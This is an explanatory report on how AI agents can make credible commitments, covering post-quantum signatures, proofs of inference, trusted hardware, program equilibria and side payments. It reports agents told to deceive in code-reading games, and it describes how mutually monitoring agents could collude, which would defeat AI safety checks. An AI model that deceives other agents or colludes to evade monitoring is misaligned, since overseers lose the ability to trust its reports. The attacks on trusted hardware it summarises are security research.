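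Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when a size parameter called the degree is extremely large. The standardized schemes use degrees between 256 and 1,024. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sees no threat to post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). ML-DSA signatures therefore remain sound for now, but CIRG expects the attack to improve and does not know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break.

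On December 2, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed separate findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's technology chief, who called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

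In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) described weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some cryptographic standards, but not NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods. Neither they nor the US government have said which standards are affected, or whether the flaws weaken or completely break them, according to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*).

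For agents that use blockchains, it matters a great deal whether the affected methods include elliptic-curve signatures, which authorize payments on both Bitcoin and Ethereum. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several unofficial suggestions that elliptic curves are affected, but no official has confirmed them. No official has announced a break in a hash function either. The December 5 statement is mildly reassuring about hash functions, because one of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from them. But this is weak evidence, because SLH-DSA doesn't need quite the same properties from a hash as a sealed bid does.

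NIST wants organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC also calls for urgent action but has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. A contract that nobody can update is therefore a poor place to keep money that an elliptic-curve key will control into the 2030s.

Secrets can also leak long after a deal is over. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a separate NSA notice warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a seller delivers an encrypted file through a public blockchain, anyone can keep a copy and decrypt it if the encryption is ever broken.

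CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. For example, a contract could require both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature before it pays, so that a forger would have to break both. The group also recommends designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* also includes this in the move to post-quantum methods.

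Replacing the signature scheme is awkward for a commitment device, because whoever can change it might install their own key and take the money. The contract could require both parties to approve any change, but they would have to do so while their old signatures were still trustworthy, and either could demand payment for agreeing.

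## Proving which program an agent runs

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker needs a lie detector because nobody can see how the agent makes its decisions. An AI agent could try to remove that need by proving which program it runs. A digital signature does not prove this, because the owner of a key can use the key with any program.

Suppose an evaluator has tested a language model, M, and found that it keeps its promises in negotiations. A sales agent asks a buyer for a $200 advance and says that it runs M. The agent's owner might be using a cheaper model, or one trained to take the money and deliver nothing. The buyer could ask for a mathematical proof that the agent runs M, a signed report from the agent's hardware, or a deposit to back the claim.

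### Proofs of inference

A language model is a long calculation. It combines a text, the prompt, with billions of fixed numbers called weights, and produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers call this inference. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the calculation gave a particular reply without revealing the weights:

1. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to M's weights, and the evaluator confirms that it tested those weights.
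2. The buyer sends a prompt and a random number, which settles any random choices in the calculation.
3. The owner runs M and computes a proof that the committed weights, this prompt and this random number give this reply.
4. The buyer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights or running M.

Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to check such sums, the sumcheck protocol. It turns a claim about a sum into claims about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so a false claim passes one test with probability at most d/F, where F is the number of points to choose from. A sum of 2^n terms takes n tests. In the system Solberg presents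 in *Sable* (2026), F is about 2^124. With polynomials of degree 3, a false sum of about a million (2^20) terms would pass all 20 tests with probability at most 60/2^124.

In practice, the prover derives the random points by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the proof later. The buyer then has to trust only the cryptography. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve both rely on hash functions, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would not by itself let anyone forge their proofs.

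The calculation must have exactly one correct answer. Ordinary inference rounds numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For one model with 32 billion weights, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The evaluator should test the whole-number version, since the buyer will deal with that one.

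### What proofs cost

In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that proving took 10 to 20 times the computing resources of inference for networks no larger than GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Proving was still impractical for larger models in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The specialized systems in the table are much faster. The figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only a rough guide.

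| System | Model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.0004 |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2.6 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 |

Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that the only earlier proof of the Maverick model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests.

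Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 41 to 50 times that of inference, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That is negligible for an agent that makes one request to approve a $200 sale. If the agent makes 500 such requests while it researches and haggles, the proofs would cost $32. The owner could save money by proving only the final decision, but then the buyer would not know how the agent arrived at the text in the final prompt.

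Smart contracts can't easily use these proofs yet. A Sable proof for one such request is 135 MiB and a FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, both far too large for an Ethereum transaction. Unless the proofs are compressed, a contract needs an oracle to check them and report the result.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a reply that the server has cut short passes as complete. Sable checks every token and the rule for when to stop. The security proofs for FlashProve's protocol are machine-checked, but its developers do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

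### Trusted hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the person who operates the machine and produce signed evidence of what they have loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for language models:

1. The owner loads M and its supporting software into a protected area. The hardware encrypts the memory there, so the machine's operator cannot read it.
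2. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The GPU supplies a similar report.
3. The buyer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one it expects for M.

The buyer learns which software the machine loaded, but gets no proof of any particular reply. The buyer also has to assume that the software does what the evaluator thinks it does, that the chip maker is honest and that nobody has broken the chip. In return, this method adds far less computing overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

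Researchers have since broken these protections several times. In October 2025, the TEE.fail team used a device attached to a server's memory to forge an Intel report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the forged report contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also demonstrated the attack against a system that checks such reports on a test blockchain. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke Nvidia's GPU reports, which depend on the same processors.

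In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel reports with a small, cheap device that makes a processor read out-of-date memory. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets a malicious cloud operator forge a report. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, extracts data from AMD's protected machines.

AMD said in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it planned no fix. Intel also treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD did assign SKYFALL an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities.

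The makers' position is a serious problem for commitment. A sales agent's owner has a reason to cheat, and also has physical access if the machine is in their office. Moving the machine to a cloud company's data centre makes a physical attack harder for the owner, but the buyer then has to trust the cloud company, which could use a software attack like Mior.

A buyer can also receive a genuine report and still send its data to the wrong server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research in which a client verified a legitimate server but was connected to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

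### Claims that stand unless someone challenges them

In an optimistic scheme, the owner states what M replied and everyone accepts the claim unless someone challenges it in time. A typical scheme works like this:

1. The owner posts a bond and publishes commitments to the model, the prompt, the reply and the intermediate results.
2. For the next 24 hours, anyone with the weights and the prompt can rerun M and challenge the claim by posting a deposit.
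3. If the results differ, the two sides repeatedly halve the calculation until they find one step on which they disagree. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.
4. The contract performs that step itself and takes the deposit of whoever got it wrong.

Before a challenge, the buyer has no proof. It relies on at least one honest party checking, and on the bond being large enough to deter the owner. The calculation must also be repeatable, or honest parties will get different results because of rounding. A model that uses only whole numbers avoids this problem. *DiFR* instead verifies ordinary inference despite such differences, but a check that tolerates some variation can also miss cheating that stays within that tolerance.

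Checkers need a reason to keep checking. Suppose using a cheaper model saves the owner $2, the bond is $100, rerunning M costs a checker $0.50, and catching a cheat earns the checker $50. Nobody would pay to check an owner who never cheated, but the owner would cheat if nobody checked. In equilibrium, someone checks 2% of claims, so the owner's expected loss from cheating is $2, the same amount cheating saves. The owner cheats on 1% of claims, so a checker's expected reward is $0.50 per check, which just covers the cost of rerunning M.

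Doubling the checker's reward to $100 would halve the rate of cheating. But a cheating owner could then get its whole bond back by challenging its own claim from another account. The contract could instead pay someone to check a random sample of claims, although a lazy checker might take the fee and approve everything.

Checks that take less computation than a full proof also help. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the owner commits to the intermediate results and reveals only a few, along randomly chosen paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. One spot check gives less certainty than a full proof, but an owner that cheats constantly has to pass many of them. If each had a 5% chance of exposing a substituted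 model, 100 independent checks would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. Because this certainty builds up over repeated checks, it gives little protection to a buyer whose only deal with the agent is worth $1 million.

### From weights to conduct

Even a perfect proof that an agent runs M shows only which calculation it performs. A careful reader can follow a short smart contract line by line and work out when it will pay, but M has billions of weights, and nobody can work out from them which commitments the agent will keep. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be hard to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

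Testing provides some evidence. If M keeps its promise in 1,000 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about 0.3% of promises in similar situations. But the owner can search for an unusual prompt that makes M break its promise, and the trials provide little evidence about how M responds to prompts chosen that way.

The owner could, for example, add an instruction that promises to this buyer don't count, and the calculation would still use M's weights. Solberg therefore requires the buyer to have the full text, including any instructions the owner has added, because a proof for a text with a hidden beginning proves a different statement. This protects the buyer but exposes the seller's confidential instructions, such as the lowest price it will accept.

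Providers can also alter a model's behaviour while it is running. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, which said the model's performance would silently degrade if a classifier detected its use for frontier AI development. The listed methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal values and adding a little extra training. An exact proof that the original weights ran on the full prompt would rule out all of these.

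Proving which program an agent runs would not rule out bad information. Many agents use tools to search the web and keep notes between conversations. Trusted hardware can measure the software for both, but the web pages and notes arrive after that measurement. A false note that the buyer has already received a refund could make an honest agent withhold one.

These gaps also matter for predictor-dependent reasoning. Suppose two companies prove that their agents both run M. If one agent is instructed to deal fairly and the other to win by any means, they may decide differently, so neither should assume that its choice mirrors the other's. A proof that covered the instructions too would give a predictor-dependent reasoner better grounds to cooperate.

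In the hitchhiker case, publishing M's weights would let the driver run M on a description of arriving in the city and see whether it pays. This could partly replace the lie detector, but only if the real agent received much the same prompt when it arrived.

### When the owner switches agents

The owner could prove that M wrote every message in the sale negotiation and still have a different program decide whether to ship. The owner could also replace M the next day, since each proof covers only the message it comes with.

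A contract can prevent this for money it holds. Suppose the seller puts $1,000 into a refund fund. The contract records a commitment to M and the exact instructions for judging complaints. It acts on a verdict only if it receives a proof that M reached that verdict from those instructions and the customer's complaint, so no other program can move the money. With trusted hardware, the protected program could instead create the account's key and keep it inside the protected area, so only that program could sign payments.

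The owner could still rerun M until it got a verdict it liked. If M wrongly rejects a valid complaint 5% of the time, 60 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one rejection. The contract can stop this by supplying the random number and accepting only one verdict for each complaint. The owner might then refuse to submit an unfavorable verdict, or switch M off, so the contract should refund the customer if no verdict arrives by the deadline.

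A contract has little control over what the owner does elsewhere. If the seller promises that M will handle all its sales, the contract cannot detect a second agent selling from another account. Verifying AI agreements between governments raises a similar difficulty. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example rule under which developers would register commitments to their models and the software around them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that recording declared work is not enough without separate safeguards against hidden work.

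If a fixed rule is enough, as with the hitchhiker's locked fare, the contract doesn't need M. A proved model is more useful when the contract has to delegate a judgment, such as whether a translation is good enough. Both parties could agree in advance on an open model and its instructions, and use it as the escrow contract's evaluator. Neither could bribe it, but the translator could run the same model privately and adjust a bad translation until it passed.

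### Secrecy and bribes

The buyer learns most about the sales agent if it can examine M's weights and instructions. But the buyer could then run a copy thousands of times to find the lowest price the agent would accept. The owner may also have spent a lot of money on the weights and not want to give them away. Agreements between programs that read each other's code involve the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy.

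Some proofs of inference leak the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable is suitable only for open models. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and lets the buyer confirm that a reply came from the same model as before, but this is useful only if someone the buyer trusts has tested that model.

Sun and colleagues warn that agents unwilling to reveal their parameters may rely on an intermediary to vouch for them, and that this invites bribery. The intermediary can misreport the parameters almost without risk, because no single agent can prove that the intermediary cheated. Requiring the intermediary to post a bond does little to help, because exposure is so unlikely. If the bribe is $1,000 and the chance of exposure is 1%, the bond has to exceed $100,000 to deter cheating. If agents stop trusting intermediaries, Sun and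 colleagues expect them to go back to predicting one another from past behaviour, and they may lose some of the gains from cooperation as a result.

An intermediary can also fail without being bribed. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

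Proofs can reduce how much the buyer has to take on trust. The owner first commits to the weights, the evaluator then chooses the test questions, and the owner returns M's answers with proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a similar approach to show that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Proving the main calculations for a 512-token test of a 13-billion-weight model takes about 131 seconds.

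If the evaluator publishes the questions, answers and proofs, anyone can check that it didn't invent the results. A bribed evaluator could still choose easy questions, or leak the questions before the owner commits to the weights. Drawing the questions at random from a large public pool would make both harder, but the owner could train M on the whole pool.

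## Agreements that depend on the other agent's program

An agent that can show which program it runs can also make promises that depend on the other agent's program. Game theorists study such promises using program games. In a program game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's owner submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the text of the other and then cooperates or defects.

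Moshe Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium for these games in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p‖q) for the move that program p makes after receiving the text of program q. If the owners submit p and q, the first owner's payoff is

U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p‖q), run(q‖p)),

where u₁ is that player's payoff in the original game. The second owner's payoff, U₂, has the same form. A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

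U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q.

In other words, neither owner can gain by submitting a different program. The definition assumes that every program eventually stops and makes a move.

### Matching an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program, often called CliqueBot, compares texts. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

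If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If the row agent's owner switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the column agent's program defects. The row agent then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 2. The same holds for the column agent, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each owner can work this out by causal reasoning, because the text one owner submits affects what the other owner's program does.

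This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy breaks it. Even one extra space would make both programs detect a mismatch and defect, leaving each agent with a payoff of 1. The same happens if two owners write the same rule in different programming languages. CliqueBot therefore works only if the owners have agreed on an exact text in advance.

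### Proving that the other program cooperates

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), whose choice depends on what the other program will do, however that program is written. DUPOC searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

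No program can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because DUPOC cooperates only when the other program will too. It defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. The proof for a program that always cooperates is fairly short, so DUPOC cooperates with it if k is large enough.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other once k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. When Critch and his co-authors put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail.

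The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". DUPOC's code makes it easy to prove that if S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, S then has a proof.

The theorem avoids the circularity by using a sentence that refers to itself. Ignoring the limit on proof length, let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

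1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Both programs find this proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

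With the limit, the programs need a proof that fits into k characters. Critch and colleagues show that such a proof exists for every k above some threshold, but they don't calculate the threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists calculating it as an open problem.

The search is also extremely slow if it goes through strings in alphabetical order. With 50 possible characters, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and a useful proof would be much longer than 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't matter to the theorem. If the right proof is the first string the programs try, they finish in a fraction of a second. But someone must first find a proof that works for both programs.

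A small change to DUPOC can reverse the result. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default, but the same argument shows that two copies of it prove each other's defection and therefore defect. The table gives the payoffs when k is large, with the row program's payoff first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
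| Always defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| CUPOD | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC produces CUPOD, and they show that two programs related in this way must make opposite moves against each other. No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

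Unlike CliqueBot, DUPOC can cooperate with a program written in another language, but that program has to be simple enough to prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving things about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### Running the other program

A program can instead run the other one and copy its move. If both programs do only this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever makes a move. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small chance, such as 5%, of cooperating immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

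When two such programs meet, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain has 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the move of the run after it, so both programs always cooperate.

A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability 5% and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.10. It would have got 2 by cooperating. With these payoffs, two copies of this program are an equilibrium if its chance of cooperating outright is at most 50%.

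Simulation works even on programs that nobody can interpret, although 20 runs of a large language model may be expensive. The program must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. For this reason, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) hides the level of simulation from the programs.

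With three agents, each program has to simulate two others. If each run has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new runs on average, so there are about 600 runs at the tenth level, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch stops at a known depth. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every equilibrium that comparing texts can.

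### Too many equilibria

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that for any two-player game, a single set of conditional commitments can make every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs an equilibrium, even if players are free not to commit. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some combination of moves, possibly chosen at random, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, which a player can always get by defecting.

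For example, suppose the row program always cooperates and the column program cooperates 60% of the time, but each defects if the other's text isn't what it expects. The row agent averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the column agent averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This lopsided deal is an equilibrium because an owner who submitted any other program would get at most 1. The reverse deal is also an equilibrium, as are equal cooperation and mutual defection.

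The theorem gives the owners no way to choose among these. If each owner submits the program that would give its own agent 2.4, the texts don't match, both programs defect and each agent gets 1. The same failure occurs in Schelling's example of two binding offers that cross in the post. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria and neglected the possibility that players fail to coordinate on one.

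Levine describes a partial remedy by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The owners jointly change the actions and incentives available to their agents in a way that leaves no owner worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play. This can make a failure less harmful, but the owners still have to agree on the change.

Some of these equilibria are also bad for outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no customers, because the others automatically match the cut, so all of them can charge the monopoly price.

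### When agents have secrets

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton study games in which they don't. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first offers a split without knowing how strong the second's army is. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war.

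The second country can prevent this war by committing to admit the inspectors only if the first has committed to a fair split and no attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with devices that allow this kind of conditional disclosure, a feasible payoff can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it would expect when the others punish it while keeping their own secrets. This includes every efficient outcome, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that players can withhold information but cannot fake it.

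They also show how programs could carry out such commitments by simulation, with a small chance ε of disclosing and cooperating outright. An owner can then gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program. This limit is about 11% of that payoff if ε is 5%, and about 2% if ε is 1%.

An agent's code may reveal a secret, such as the lowest price a sales agent will accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data separate from the strategy code. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only the resulting moves and permitted disclosures. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Either way, the agents need attestation to show that they run the code they have disclosed.

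### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Programs used to be very bad at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, December 2025) tested twelve models on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84.2% of the time with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve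 chance. All of these models are well over a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

An accuracy of 88% would still be low for a binding agreement. The test also used strategies whose authors were not trying to fool a reader, and it covered play against only one opponent. A dishonest owner could write a program that always cooperates with that opponent and defects against everyone else.

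The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs that played against each other. They told some agents to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

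The deceptive agents wrote the most programs designed to exploit or mislead, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and far less afterwards. The agents continued to adapt between matches, and only 9.9% of new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's last one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that repaid cooperation with cooperation.

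Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

These experiments are weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The agents played many rounds, and cooperation can survive in a repeated game even if nobody reads code. An agent could also replace its program after the other agent had read it, so the program was a weak commitment.

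In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary language rather than code. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, the narrow winner was to share if and only if the recipient would share in return. When both players use this strategy, its text allows either both to share or both to keep everything. The model chose sharing, but the documents didn't require it. Players who rely on such texts must therefore trust the interpreter, much as the parties to an escrow contract trust its evaluator.

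### How much each program has to see

Real agents rarely see each other's full code. In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues examined how much of it agents need to see. They started with programs that have full access to each other's code and proved the outcomes in the proof assistant Lean. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail.

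They then calculated the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chose among eight of these programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. Each player scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the other player −1. In some equilibria both players always cooperated, in others both always defected, and in one they both cooperated 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation.

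To model partial access, the researchers gave each program a set of probabilities over what the other program might be. A program cooperates if the probability that the other is one it would cooperate with reaches a chosen threshold, which they call its caution. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes.

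Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 when programs learned about each other's behaviour and 0.07 when they learned about each other's code. With a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

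The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not at a single threshold. The researchers expect frontier language models to behave similarly, but have not tested this.

A more general theorem in the same paper applies when each owner can always change what its program does without changing what the other program sees. If nobody randomizes over programs, the possible outcomes are then the same as in the original game, so both programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing an agent from the outside may therefore not be enough to support cooperation. An owner that knows which inputs the tester uses can submit a program that cooperates on those and defects on all others.

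### Collusion

Owners do not always want their agents to cooperate with each other. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's expense claims and rewards each for reporting the other. Each agent does better by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the company wants the agents to defect.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases like this one. Several AI safety methods have agents criticize or monitor each other and would fail if the agents colluded. The researchers conclude that designers of such methods should control how much the agents can learn about one another. Levine warns that people may be unable to detect this kind of collusion.

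Limiting what agents see may be difficult. Two copies of the same model already have a lot of information about each other, and when caution was low, very little transparency was enough to make cooperation possible. The company could use unrelated models as checkers, but the same agents may need to be open with each other when they trade.

### What a blockchain allows

Smart contracts meet some of the assumptions of a program game. Their compiled code is public, and an Ethereum contract can look up the hash of another contract's code, so it could easily play CliqueBot's strategy.

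But two contracts with identical code can behave differently. Two copies of the cupcake machine could have different owners, for instance, because each contract stores its owner's address separately from its code. A contract can also forward requests to another contract that its administrator can replace. One contract generally can't read another's stored data unless the other has a function that reveals it. The agents, or the people behind them, therefore have to inspect the stored data and any contracts that receive forwarded requests from outside the blockchain before they commit any money.

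An Ethereum contract can't feasibly run DUPOC's search for a proof, because every computer on the network would have to repeat it and Ethereum limits how much computation a transaction can do. An owner could find the proof on its own computer and submit it, but the proof would have to be short enough for the contract to check.

A contract can run another contract to see what it does, but the second contract may be able to detect which contract is calling it and cooperate only when tested. Oesterheld's program also needs a random number, and a contract has no private source of randomness because all the computers running it must reach the same result. If a rival can predict the number, it can defect exactly when the program is about to cooperate unconditionally.

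These difficulties mostly disappear if both agents sign a single contract. The contract described earlier for swapping two tokens does nothing until it holds both, so neither agent's program has to analyse the other's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats ordinary legal contracts the same way, with each party's commitment depending on the other's. The agents still have to agree on which contract to sign, and each will prefer the one that gives it 2.4.

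## Contracts that pay for cooperation

The token-swap contract prevents defection by carrying out the trade itself. Many deals involve acts that no contract can perform, such as writing a report. For these deals, two agents can sign a contract that leaves both free to defect but moves money between them depending on what they do. Economists call this money a side payment. It is a zero-sum change to the game's payoffs, because one agent always gains exactly what the other pays.

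### How large the payment has to be

Suppose the two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator an amount t. If both make the same move, neither pays.

| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Row agent defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when t is above 1, which makes it strictly dominant for both agents. With t = 1.5, each agent gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does.

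A causal reasoner that has signed this contract cooperates with both a stranger and its twin, without having to predict what either will do. It has a reason to sign because each agent gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

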